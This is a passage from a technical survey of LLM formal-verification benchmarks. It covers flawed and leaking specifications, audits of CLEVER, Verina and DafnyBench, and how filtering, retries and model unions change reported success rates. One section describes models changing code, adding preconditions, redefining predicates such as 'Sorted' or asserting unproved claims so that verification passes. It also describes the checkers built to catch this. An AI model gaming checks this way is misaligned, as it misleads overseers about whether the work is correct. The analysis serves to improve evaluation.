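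The errors both raised and lowered success rates on CLEVER. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved them correct against the reference for 104 of the 161 problems, or 65%. It solved 70 of the 78 problems with no known fault, or 90%, so the faulty problems lowered its overall score. But its other 34 successes were on problems that the audit had marked as flawed. Flawed problems made up a similar share of the successes of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

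Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems whose error weakened the specification, and on 21 of the other 64 flawed ones. Some of those 13 programs may still do what the description asks, because a correct program can satisfy a weak specification, but the proofs don't show that they do.

CLEVER also asks models to write a specification of their own and prove it equivalent to the hidden reference. Ye and colleagues had already objected that this method of scoring assumes a sound and complete reference. Sosso and colleagues found a further problem in the theorem that models have to prove, which has this form:

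∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

Here f is any implementation, x is any input, and P and Q are the two specifications. If no implementation can satisfy either P or Q on every input, both sides are false for every f, so the theorem is true even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such empty equivalences during the audit.

### Specifications that repeat the program

A specification can also be free of all these errors and leak the implementation. Loughridge and colleagues print two examples from CloverBench, the shorter of which is this one:

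```dafny
method Triple(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 3 * x
{
  r := x * 3;
}
```

The other, `UpdateElements`, adds 3 to one element of an array and sets another to 516. Its postconditions state these two changes and require everything else to stay the same. A model could write the code by turning the equations in the first two postconditions into assignments.

This leakage does no harm in DafnyBench, which already supplies the code, but in vericoding, solving `Triple` shows little more than that the model can copy a formula.

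*CLEVER* tries to prevent this by requiring its specifications to be non-computable, meaning that Lean cannot run them to obtain the answer. The paper illustrates the rule with Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A leaking specification gives the first two values and an equation for computing every later one, and a model can copy these into its program.

The non-computable version defines the Fibonacci numbers as a relation between a position and a value. Two facts give the first two values, and a rule makes each later value the sum of the two before it. The relation determines every Fibonacci number, but a program cannot call it to get one.

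A second example is a function that returns true if a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. In the leaking version, the specification is that the result is true exactly when both conditions hold. GPT-4o copied the two conditions into its program, and the proof needed little more than expanding definitions. In the non-computable version, four separate implications replace that statement. GPT-4o wrote its own test, which compared the list with its reverse, and its proof failed.

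### How much leakage is avoidable

Bursuc and colleagues doubt that specifications can avoid leakage. They expect at least "the spirit of" the implementation to show through and models to use it. They agree that specification writers are responsible for limiting this, and cite CLEVER as an example. In their own benchmark, they partly prevent copying with ghost functions, which Dafny and Verus allow in specifications and proofs but not in executable code. If `Largest` were a ghost function, the one-line solution would no longer work. The model would have to write its own program and prove that it gives the same result as `Largest`.

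Some tasks can't be fully specified without describing how to solve them. An MD5 checksum is defined as the output of a particular series of steps, so a full specification has to describe those steps. CLEVER omits this problem, partly for that reason and partly because its builders found no suitable Lean library. CLEVER's specification for adding two numbers requires `res - x - y = 0` instead of `res = x + y`. This prevents a model from copying the answer word for word, but the model needs only elementary algebra to recover the sum.

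Even a non-computable definition can reveal the algorithm. One CLEVER problem uses a relation, like the one for Fibonacci numbers, to define a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. In the vericoding experiments, GPT-5 solved it with a function that keeps four consecutive values and, at each step, adds their sum to the end and drops the oldest. The specification gave the rule for the next value, but GPT-5 still had to work out how to store the values and prove by induction that they satisfied the relation.

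Avoiding leakage also has a cost. CLEVER's specifications took an average of 25 minutes each to write and another 15 to review, and the result can be harder to check than a direct definition. The four implications in the palindrome example are:

- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true.
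- If the sum is more than w, the result is not true.

The last two are just the contrapositives of the first two. Nothing requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false satisfies the specification. Sosso and colleagues also list this problem among those with a flawed reference.

The rule against leakage may have contributed to errors like this one, although Sosso and colleagues did not test that. Someone who avoids writing "true exactly when" has to combine several weaker statements to get the same meaning, and can easily leave one out. The leaking version of the palindrome specification is a single line without this gap.

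## How benchmark builders test their specifications

Half of CLEVER's hand-written specifications contained errors that a verifier could not detect. To find such errors, a builder has to compare the specification with something else, such as the natural-language description, a list of right and wrong answers, or a second specification.

### Clover's six checks

Sun and colleagues built CloverBench to test Clover, a procedure that checks whether a description, a specification and a piece of code agree. If they do, a model that sees only one of the three should be able to rebuild either of the others. Clover makes six checks:

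1. Dafny verifies the code against the specification.
2. GPT-4 writes new code from the specification. Clover runs the old and new code on five inputs and compares the outputs.
3. GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description. Dafny must prove it equivalent to the old one.
4. GPT-4 writes a new description from the specification. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether it means the same as the old one.
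5. GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and Clover compares outputs as in step 2.
6. GPT-4 writes a new description from the code, and GPT-4 compares the descriptions as in step 4.

In step 3, GPT-4 wrote a precondition and two postconditions from a one-line description of the program that finds the largest element of an array. The original specification had `a.Length >= 1` where GPT-4 wrote `a.Length > 0`, and it combined both postconditions in one line. Dafny proved the two specifications equivalent, which it could not have done if the original had lacked one of the postconditions.

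Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs in CloverBench with one run of each check. It accepted 52 when each check had ten runs and needed to succeed only once. In both settings it rejected all 240 deliberately wrong variants, although Dafny accepts every one of them. The table shows the results with ten runs, and each column covers 60 programs.

| Check | Correct programs passed | Rejected when only the specification was weakened | Rejected when the description was weakened to match |
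|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code meets specification | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Specification to code | 57 | 16 | 21 |
| 3. Description to specification | 53 | 60 | 30 |
| 4. Specification to description | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| 5. Description to code | 56 | 4 | 18 |
| 6. Code to description | 60 | 0 | 43 |

Step 3 caught every specification that had become weaker than its description. It caught only half of the weakened specifications whose descriptions were equally weak, because the two matched. Step 6 caught many of the rest, because the code still did more than the description stated.

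GPT-4 judged descriptions leniently, often overlooking missing information unless the two texts contradicted each other. Comparing code on five inputs can also miss a difference. Most of the correct programs that Clover rejected failed because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, so a newer model would probably do better. Clover rejected every incorrect variant, but that result is harder to generalise because Sun and colleagues made the variants themselves, and accidental mistakes may be harder to spot.

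A simpler method is to have a model compare the specification and the description directly. *AxDafny* (2026) did this for 250 Dafny specifications. Automatic scans found no missing or trivially true postconditions, but the model flagged 14 specifications (5.6%) that didn't match their problems. The builders revised all 14 before release.

### Faults in the hand-written MBPP programs

Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on the 50 programs that Misu and colleagues had translated from MBPP by hand. Seventeen were out of scope, 15 because they used helper functions or predicates and two because their descriptions didn't determine a single output. Of the other 33, Clover accepted 24, all of which Sun and colleagues judged correct. It rejected the remaining nine, of which six were the faulty programs mentioned earlier and three were correct.

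That is a fault rate of 18%. The Dafny proofs could not have revealed these faults, because five were preconditions that contradicted the descriptions, which Dafny doesn't read, and the other was a weak postcondition, which only made a proof easier. If the 17 unchecked programs had faults at the same rate, about three more would be wrong.

The faults may also have affected the rest of MBPP-DFY-153, because GPT-4 used the 50 programs as worked examples when it wrote the other 103.

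How the faults affect later suites depends on what those suites reused. In DafnyBench, a precondition that contradicts the description does little harm, because the model only has to restore annotations to code that already meets the specification. The vericoding benchmark took specifications from DafnyBench and removed the code, so any faulty specification would require a different program from the one described. Verina used 49 of the 50 programs, but Ye and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and had at least two authors review each task, which gave them a chance to correct the faults.

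### Testing specifications on right and wrong answers

Ye and colleagues also gave every Verina task a set of tests for its specification. A positive test contains a valid input with the right output, and the specification must accept it. A negative test contains an invalid input or a wrong output, and the specification must reject it. In one task, the program removes the element at a given position, counting from zero. Its tests for the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 include these:

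| Test | Position | Output | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | None |
| Negative | 5 | None given | The array has no position 5 |
| Negative | 2 | 1, 2, 4 | The result is too short |
| Negative | 2 | 2, 2, 4, 5 | An earlier element has changed |
| Negative | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 4 | A later element is wrong |

The postcondition has three parts, and each wrong output violates a different one. If the builders had left out any part, the specification would have accepted one of these outputs.

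For Verina, Ye and colleagues made at least three negative tests from each positive one, except where the output is true or false, since only one wrong answer then exists. The median task has five positive tests and 12 negative ones. Every reference specification passed its own tests, but some were still faulty.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found the remaining faults partly by generating many more wrong outputs. For each of the benchmark's test inputs, their tool checks that the precondition accepts the input and that the postcondition accepts the expected output. It then searches for any other output that the postcondition accepts, trying random values and small changes to the expected output, such as deleting an element from a list or flipping true to false. The tool found 13 faults in Verina and 18 in CLEVER within a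 day on one laptop.

The search assumes that each input has only one right answer and can only use the inputs in the test set. When Feng and colleagues had a model write new specifications for Verina, seven contained errors that a model acting as a judge had missed. Testing caught two of them, and three of the other five were wrong only in edge cases the tests did not reach.

CLEVER's rule against specification leakage also makes testing harder, because it leads to non-computable specifications, and a test has to evaluate the specification on particular values. This may be why Feng and colleagues do not list the palindrome problem among the faults, although its specification accepts a program that always returns false.

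### Post2Exe

Xie and colleagues tested VeriContest's specifications on a larger scale. For each problem, a model wrote a program to generate inputs, and Verus had to prove that those inputs satisfied the precondition. Running the reference solution on them produced the right outputs. Wrong outputs came from flawed model-written solutions, small automatic changes to the code, and direct changes to the right outputs. The median problem has about 270 positive tests and 2,610 negative ones.

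A tool called Post2Exe then translates the postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that checks whether the postcondition holds for a given input and output. The program should return true for every positive test and false for every negative one.

One problem, LeetCode 34, is to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition didn't require each result to be −1 or a non-negative position, so it accepted −9 and −8. The binary search from DafnyBench has a similar gap. Post2Exe exposed 60 weak postconditions in VeriContest, and Xie and colleagues sent them back to their coding agent for revision.

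Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People reviewed the rest, including those that quantify over an unbounded range of values.

### Correct programs with faulty specifications

Builders can also run hidden tests on the finished program, but a failure there is only indirect evidence about the specification. Of the fully verified programs from Vempaty and colleagues' system, 11.48% failed such tests on MBPP and 14.82% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. These failures could come from weak specifications, but also from errors in the tests, the translation, the implementation, the way the program's components fit together, or the code that connects the program to the tests. The program could also have run out of time or memory.

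Program tests also miss many faulty specifications. Vempaty and colleagues took the programs that passed the hidden tests on the LeetCode problems and applied VeriContest's full end-to-end scoring, which required the precondition to be equivalent to the reference precondition and the postcondition to pass Post2Exe.

| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,545 |
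| Also passed the hidden tests | 1,316 |
| Also passed all the end-to-end checks | 535 |

Only 40.7% of the verified programs that passed the tests also passed the final stage. Because these programs had already been verified and tested, the two specification checks probably caused most of the 781 failures. A program can pass every test even if its specification allows wrong answers.

Some of the 781 specifications may be good, because the scoring requires the precondition to match the reference exactly and so also rejects a specification that covers a few extra inputs.

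### Proving two specifications equivalent

*CLEVER* requires a model to prove its own specification equivalent to a hidden reference. This is stricter than testing because the proof must cover every input and rule out both weaker and stronger specifications. The model must also find the proof. The CLEVER team's handwritten equivalence proofs for a few practice problems took between 29 and 82 lines.

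In the original 2025 evaluation, the best method proved equivalence for three of 161 problems, and no method solved more than one problem from start to finish. On Verina, OpenAI's o3 wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of tasks. Verina's scorer also tries to prove that the specifications agree, but it uses tests if it finds no proof. The models and problems differ, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole gap, but three successes out of 161 was a poor measure of how well models could write specifications.

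By 2026, finding the proof was no longer the main obstacle. Sosso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one specification for each CLEVER problem, attempt the equivalence proof, and explain any failure.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 |
| Claude blamed the reference | 66 |
| Claude judged both to be defensible readings | 22 |
| Claude blamed its own specification | 9 |
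| Claude blamed both | 1 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

Claude gets credit for 59 specifications (37%) under CLEVER's rule, or 147 (91%) if those in the second and third rows also count. The higher figure relies on Claude's judgement of its own work, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments and found them reliable.

The defensible differences most often concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covers. If the task is to return the largest element of a list, one specification might allow any result for an empty list, while another requires 0. Both fit a description that doesn't mention empty lists, but they are not equivalent. Sosso and colleagues tried to address this by asking Claude to write specifications for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. Claude wrote 290, but only 15 matched a reference, and these covered 11 problems.

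Feng and colleagues compared their generated specifications with 188 of Verina's references. With help from Aristotle, an AI theorem prover for Lean, they established that 150 pairs were equivalent. Of the other 38, the reference was at fault in 16 and the generated specification in five. They considered the differences in the remaining 17 acceptable. A failed equivalence proof is therefore a good reason to inspect both specifications before marking the new one wrong. The comparison took about eight hours, while the tests that found 13 of the 16 faulty references took nine minutes.

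### Proving that only one answer is allowed

A builder can also look for weakness without a second specification or a set of expected answers. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if some input has more than one. Their tool produces a proof or a counterexample that anyone can recheck. For the method that finds the largest element, a simplified version of the strength check looks like this:

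```dafny
method CheckStrength(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  var first := FindLargest(a);
  var second := FindLargest(a);
  assert first == second;
}
```

Because Dafny checks calls using only the method's specification, it can prove the assertion only if the specification forces the results to be equal. With both postconditions, each result is in the array and at least as large as the other, so they must be equal. If the specification only required the result to be in the array, Dafny could not prove the assertion.

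An assertion can fail even when the specification is strong enough, because the solver may need more help to prove it. DafnyCert therefore searches for a program that meets the same specification but gives a different output. It makes small changes to the original program, keeps the versions that Dafny verifies, and runs them on generated inputs until one gives a different output from the original.

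In one example, the task is to find how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The postcondition requires only a non-negative result. DafnyCert replaced the whole method body with `result := 0`, which Dafny accepted. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

Many weak specifications fail this easily. In a sample of 431 weak ones, replacing the body with default values was enough to expose 69%.

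Silva and colleagues applied the method to 218 programs that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had written for MBPP problems. People had labelled 185 of the specifications strong, but 19 of those (10%) were weak. This suggests that human reviewers miss some weak specifications. Human reviewers also selected the 103 GPT-4 programs in MBPP-DFY-153, although those are not the same set as the 218, which include answers to several different prompts.

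The error rate was much higher in VeriEquivBench, a set of LeetCode problems in Dafny. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70%) were weak. The labels indicate which step of an automatic process produced each specification, and nobody had assessed the specifications themselves.

DafnyCert settled 91% of the 3,910 methods in the study automatically, and the rest needed extra work. Its definition of strength does not depend on the description, so the result does not show whether a specification matches the description. A specification that allows the position of any largest element counts as weak even if the description allows that too. A specification can also be strong but wrong if it determines a single answer to a different problem. Silva and colleagues found one such case among the MBPP programs.

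### Later audits and corrections

| Audit | Specifications examined | Faults found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 189 in Verina | 16 | Verina's authors addressed 15 and were reviewing the other |
| Feng and colleagues | 161 in CLEVER | 18, including one in a reference program | CLEVER's authors acknowledged them but had not yet released fixes |
| Sosso and colleagues | 161 in CLEVER | 80 | CLEVER's authors accepted all of them and were preparing a corrected release |
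| Silva and colleagues | 185 from MBPP, labelled strong | 19 | The audit supplies new labels with evidence for each |

The two CLEVER audits show how much the number of faults found depends on the method. Random testing found at most 18 of the 80 faulty references that the agents later identified. Sosso and colleagues based their verdicts on Claude's runs, but results from the other two models they tested largely agreed, and at least one of them also identified the reference as faulty in nearly all the same problems.

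Sosso and colleagues also found four problems that were impossible because of fixed parts of the benchmark other than the specifications. Two depended on mathematical conjectures that were open at the time, one had a faulty helper definition, and one lacked a precondition.

Trying to prove a program correct for every problem would have exposed some of CLEVER's impossible specifications, but its builders wrote such proofs for only a small random sample. Verina has reference proofs for 46 of its 189 tasks, while VeriContest has one for every problem. But such proofs don't reveal when a specification is too weak. When Sosso and colleagues had agents try to prove programs correct, this exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. On most of the others, the agents completed the proof despite the fault.

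The same limit applies to the Lean proofs of all 1,007 VeriContest problems. Serbanuta and colleagues checked their restated specifications against VeriContest's own tests and specifications, so a weakness that Xie and colleagues missed could carry over into the Lean version unnoticed.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, lets the models being tested report faults. An agent may submit, instead of a solution, a machine-checked proof that the reference code violates its specifications, that no program can satisfy one of them, or that several contradict each other. The benchmark does not count a faulty task as the agent's failure. The builders used these reports to correct tasks during development. However, all three kinds of proof concern requirements that the reference code does not meet or that no program can meet. A weak specification is easier to meet, so an agent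 would have no reason to report it.

None of these audits covers all of DafnyBench or the vericoding benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues note in their appendix that they checked the NumPy specifications by hand but need to recheck them because "some specs have slipped past".

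## How filtering and scoring rules change the reported rate

Even if every specification is right, a success rate depends on which tasks the builder keeps and which answers the scorer accepts. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus restored enough annotations to verify about 530 of DafnyBench's 782 programs, which Loughridge and colleagues reported as 67.8%. The same answers would score 56% if the benchmark left out programs that needed no annotations, and could score as much as 74% if it left out broken programs instead.

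### Tasks that need no annotations

Loughridge and colleagues also ran Dafny on the stripped programs without using a model, and 210 of them (26.9%) verified. This no-model baseline is the score a system would get by returning every file unchanged. About 320 of Claude's 530 successes therefore came from the 572 programs that needed work, a success rate of about 56% on those programs.

If r is the reported rate and b is the no-model baseline, the rate on the non-trivial tasks is (r − b)/(1 − b), assuming the model solves every trivial task. A model can fail a trivial task by adding a false invariant, but then more of its successes must have come from non-trivial tasks, so the formula gives a lower bound on the rate for those tasks.

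| Model | All 782 programs | The 572 that needed annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.0% | 2% |

Including programs that already verify without added annotations makes models look more alike. Claude's score is about 1.5 times GPT-3.5's on the full set, but 2.4 times on the programs that needed annotations. Nearly all of CodeLlama's 28% comes from programs that already verified. Loughridge and colleagues found that it could copy these programs but could not add the missing annotations to the others.

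The share of trivial tasks also varies by source. It is 20% for the GitHub programs, 37% for CloverBench and 44% for the MBPP translations, so a suite with a larger share of MBPP translations has a higher baseline.

Some programs are trivial because they are simple. Banerjee and colleagues count 182 programs in DafnyBench that have no loops and so need no loop invariants. *DAISY* (2025), which describes a tool for restoring missing assertions, gives another reason. Many assertions in DafnyBench are small tests, like the one in the `Main` method that checks `FindSmallest` on the array 1, 2, 3, and deleting them leaves Dafny with less to prove.

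Whether a task is trivial also depends on what the model has to write. Ma and colleagues used SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects, with the verifier Nagini. For the annotation task, they kept only the 257 programs whose reference proofs contain annotations, because Nagini proves the rest without them. They kept all 500 for the task of writing code and proof together, because the model must still write the implementation even if its proof is automatic. Their DafnyBench annotation task uses all 782 programs, so annotation scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

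### Recalculating the Verus-Bench scores

AutoVerus solved 137 of the 150 tasks that Yang and colleagues kept for Verus-Bench, and the GPT-4o baseline solved 67. The table shows how the scores would change if the suite also included the 88 trivial tasks and 31 non-linear Diffy programs that they left out, assuming both systems solved every trivial task and failed every Diffy program.

| Tasks counted | Total | AutoVerus | Baseline | Gap in percentage points |
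|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 150 | 91.3% | 44.7% | 47 |
| With the 88 trivial tasks | 238 | 94.5% | 65.1% | 29 |
| With the 31 Diffy programs | 181 | 75.7% | 37.0% | 39 |
| With both | 269 | 83.6% | 57.6% | 26 |

AutoVerus solves 70 more tasks than the baseline in every row, but the gap in their success rates ranges from 26 to 47 percentage points. The last two rows use the pessimistic assumption that both systems would fail every Diffy program, so they give lower limits for each system's rate.

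Rejecting trivial tasks made sense for comparing two tools, because tasks that both are sure to solve cannot show a difference between them. But an estimate of how often AutoVerus would succeed on ordinary functions, many of which need no annotations, should include the trivial tasks.

### Seventy broken programs in DafnyBench

Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of DafnyBench's 782 stripped programs did not compile. The original programs were fine, but the script that deleted their annotations sometimes removed only part of an invariant that ran over several lines. Suppose the author of `FindSmallest` had split one invariant like this:

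```dafny
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==>
      m <= a[k]
```

Deleting only the first line leaves `m <= a[k]` stranded between the loop's header and its body, where it is a syntax error.

A model that left the stray text as it was could not solve the broken tasks, so it could score at most 712 out of 782, or 91.0%. A model could get past this limit by restoring the missing first line of the invariant or deleting the rest of it. The prompt included the instruction "Do not ever modify the given lines", but the scoring rule prohibited changes only to preconditions and postconditions.

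Later results suggest that models exceeded the limit of 712 programs. When Bursuc and colleagues reran the original benchmark in 2025, the models together solved about 757 programs. Unless someone had already repaired the files, those must include at least 45 of the broken ones. *AxDafny* reports 725 successes for a single system but does not say whether its files were repaired.

Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 broken programs by using Dafny's own parser to identify the annotations. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 3.58 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 3.96, or about 28 and 31 programs. Neither model gained all 70, probably because each had already solved some of them before the repair and could not solve others even after it.

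The 74% rate for Claude 3 Opus therefore assumes that it had solved none of the broken programs, which is the most favourable case. On the same assumption, its rate is 64% if both the broken and the trivial programs are left out. The repairs may also have raised the no-model baseline, because a program that does not compile cannot verify, even if it needs no annotations.

### One attempt or many

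Most evaluations let a model try again after a failure and show it the verifier's error messages. In 2024, the best models solved about 54% of DafnyBench on the first attempt. Their scores levelled off at around 65% after five attempts, and the highest score after ten was 67.8%.

| System and benchmark | First attempt | With more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2024, DafnyBench | about 54% | 67.8% within 10 |
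| Gemini 3.1 Pro, DafnyBench | 68.5% | 92.7% within 20 |
| GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, DafnyBench | 54.6% | 88.9% within 20 |
| AutoVerus with GPT-4o, Verus-Bench | 81.3% | 91.3% within 3 |

*AxDafny* lists Gemini's 68.5% in the same column as the 68% from 2024, although Gemini had one attempt and the older model had ten. On its first attempt, the older model scored about 54%, so a reader who misses the difference in attempts could wrongly conclude that models had hardly improved in two years.

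More attempts explain only part of the gains in the second and third rows, because AxDafny also keeps notes on earlier failures and has a second model review each answer. Most of AxDafny's improvement on DafnyBench came within the first five rounds.

The amount of work in one "attempt" also varies widely. For Loughridge and colleagues, an attempt is one answer from the model, while for AutoVerus it is a complete run of a system that generates, merges and repairs many candidate proofs. AutoVerus produced 2,637 candidates for 150 tasks over the whole evaluation, or about 18 per task.

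Yang and colleagues deal with this by also comparing the two systems under equal limits on time and model calls. With 30 seconds per task, AutoVerus solved 81 tasks and the baseline solved fewer than 40. *SkillForge* instead reports the first-attempt rate, the rate after up to five attempts, and the average number of attempts per successful task.

Evaluators can also draw several independent answers without showing the model its errors. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k answers succeeds. If each answer to a task has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, that is about 67%.

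How much pass@k rises with k depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 20%. One always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others, so its pass@5 is still 20%. The other has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so its expected pass@5 is 67%.

Two pass@k scores with the same k are not comparable if the prompts differ. *ATLAS* (2025) reports a pass@5 of 65.8% on the 178 MBPP test problems for a small trained model, compared with 53.4% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 reached 64% on the same problems within five attempts when Misu and colleagues gave it their most elaborate prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4 trails the trained model by about two points instead of 12.

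### Pooling the answers of several models

A model union counts a task as solved if any of several models solves it. The success rates in the abstract of the vericoding paper are for a union of nine models, and all are well above the best single model's score.

| Tasks, from Bursuc and colleagues | Best single model | Model union |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding in Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
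| Vericoding in Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Vericoding in Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |
| DafnyBench annotations | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96.8% |

The union is useful for identifying tasks that none of the tested models solved, but not for predicting how well a single model will do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives both DafnyBench figures alongside the 68% from 2024. Only the 89% can fairly be compared with the 68%, because each comes from a single model.

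A union also involves many more attempts, up to 45 on a vericoding task with nine models and five attempts each. Bursuc and colleagues did not restart any model from scratch on the same task, so their results cannot show how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from trying more often. Repeated runs of one model can help a lot. On AlgoVeri, ten runs doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score in Dafny.

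The DafnyBench union covers seven models, but four of them attempted only some of the 782 programs. GLM-4.5, for instance, attempted 278. Running all seven models on every program could have raised the union but not lowered it.

Pooling can also happen within a single system. Ma and colleagues trained one model to write code with its proof and another to write only annotations. The scorer checks each answer as the first model wrote it, checks it again with the second model's annotations, and keeps the better result. This raised the success rate from 88.7% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench programs and from 87.5% to 100% on SWE-Proof.

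### Checking what the model changed

In annotation tasks, models usually return the whole program because annotations can go in many places. A model may therefore also change the code or the specification. The verifier checks only the version it receives, so the scorer has to compare that version with the original.

Some of the changes models make to a program look harmless. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a loop that set a total to zero on its first pass and added array elements on later passes. GPT-4 moved the reset to before the loop, so the new program also added the first element, which the original had skipped. Banerjee and colleagues show a model changing a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`, which let it use a simpler invariant. DafnyBench's published rule would allow both changes. Banerjee and colleagues say that such changes inflated earlier scores, but do not estimate by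 how much.

AutoVerus includes a checker that looks for three kinds of change:

- **Changed code.** It removes all the proof text from both versions and compares the remaining Rust code by its structure.
- **Changed specification.** It compares the preconditions and postconditions.
- **Unproved claims.** It searches for statements that tell Verus to accept something without proof.

The checker rejected 326 of the 2,637 candidates, or 12.4%. Without it, the success rate would not necessarily have been 12.4% too high, because some rejected candidates would have failed verification anyway, and a task with a rejected candidate may also have had a valid one.

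Scorers also differ in how strictly they compare specifications. *AxDafny* requires every original precondition and postcondition to remain but allows new ones, so that a model can write helper lemmas with their own specifications. By itself, this rule would let a model add a precondition to the main method and so prove that method correct for fewer inputs. Ma and colleagues reject any added, altered or missing clause.

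Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, used a model to review 292 programs and found one in which the proof-writing step had added preconditions. The task description implied them, but the fixed specification did not contain them.

A specification's meaning can also change while its clauses stay the same. If a postcondition is `Sorted(result)`, a model could weaken it by redefining `Sorted` to be true of every list. *AxDafny* relies on a second model to catch such changes.

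Rules about what a model may add also affect the score. GPT-5.5 in the AxDafny system solved 88.9% of the DafnyBench tasks under the standard rules and 92.0% when it could also introduce helper lemmas.

### When correct programs are too slow

Some evaluations require more than verification. *SkillForge* separately reports how many verified programs are also equivalent to a reference implementation. *AxDafny* translates verified Dafny programs into Python and runs them on the original competitive-programming tests, which limit time and memory.

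| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified | Also passed the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 |

All the programs that failed ran out of time or memory, mostly time, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications constrain the result but not the running time, so a model can use a slow algorithm that is easier to prove correct. Translation from Dafny to Python also causes part of the slowdown, because Dafny's sets and maps can run more slowly in Python than native ones.

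### Choosing tasks that look solvable

A benchmark builder can also raise the success rate before testing by keeping only problems that suit the verifier. Yu and Martins did this openly for a benchmark in Why3, another verification system that uses SMT solvers. They wanted to know whether some ways of writing a program make it easier to verify, so they needed tasks with several plausible solutions.

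| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Start with a collection of LeetCode problems | about 2,900 |
| Keep problems about simple values, arrays and lists | about 1,000 |
| Keep those that a model judged suitable for formal specification and for several kinds of solution | about 150 |
| Keep those with acceptable specifications for both arrays and lists | 73 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications. Yu and Martins accepted a specification if, after at most one repair, Why3 could read it and prove a set of facts taken from the problem's examples. They describe the result as a controlled benchmark, deliberately biased towards manageable specifications and data types that solvers handle well, rather than a representative sample of LeetCode problems.

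For each task, models wrote four programs, one recursive and one with loops for both arrays and lists. The results can be reported in several ways:

| What counts as a success | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A program verifies at the first attempt | 96 of 292 | 32.9% |
| A program verifies after up to two repairs | 154 of 292 | 52.7% |
| The recursive array program for a task verifies after repairs | 44 of 73 | 60.3% |
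| At least one of the four programs for a task verifies after repairs | 49 of 73 | 67.1% |

The selection does little harm to the comparison between the four kinds of program, because all four are tested on the same tasks. It matters more to someone who wants to turn a LeetCode problem into a verified program, because failing to produce an acceptable specification also counts as a failure. Of the roughly 150 tasks that reached the specification step, 49 ended with a verified program, or about 33%. This rate may understate what the method can do, since some rejected tasks may have had an acceptable specification for arrays or lists but not both.

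## What counts as contamination when the answer is a proof

A model may also do well on a task because the task was in its training data. For a quiz question, that means the question and its answer. For a verification task, the training data may have included the exercise in words, a Python solution, the formal specification, the verified program, or a version in another verification language, and these reveal very different amounts of the answer.

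### What each text gives away

One of the 50 MBPP exercises that Misu and colleagues translated by hand asks for a method that matches a word containing the letter z. This is their Dafny solution with the variables renamed:

```dafny
method ContainsZ(w: string) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==>
    (exists i :: 0 <= i < |w| && (w[i] == 'z' || w[i] == 'Z'))
{
  found := false;
  for i := 0 to |w|
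    invariant 0 <= i <= |w|
    invariant found <==>
      (exists k :: 0 <= k < i && (w[k] == 'z' || w[k] == 'Z'))
  {
    if w[i] == 'z' || w[i] == 'Z' {
      found := true;
      break;
    }
  }
}
```

Here `|w|` is the length of the word, and `<==>` means "if and only if". The method scans the word and stops at the first z. Under the second invariant, `found` is true exactly when the part already scanned contains a z.

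Suppose a vericoding benchmark supplies the header and the postcondition. How much work remains depends on what the model saw in training:

| Text seen in training | What the model already has | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise in words | The purpose of the method | The algorithm, the Dafny code and the invariants |
| A Python solution | The algorithm | The Dafny code and the invariants |
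| The Dafny specification | Nothing beyond what the task supplies | The algorithm, the Dafny code and the invariants |
| The verified Dafny program | The whole answer | Nothing |
| A verified Verus version | The algorithm and the content of the invariants | How to write both in Dafny |
| A verified Lean version | The algorithm and the idea of the proof | The Dafny code, and invariants if the Lean proof used induction instead |

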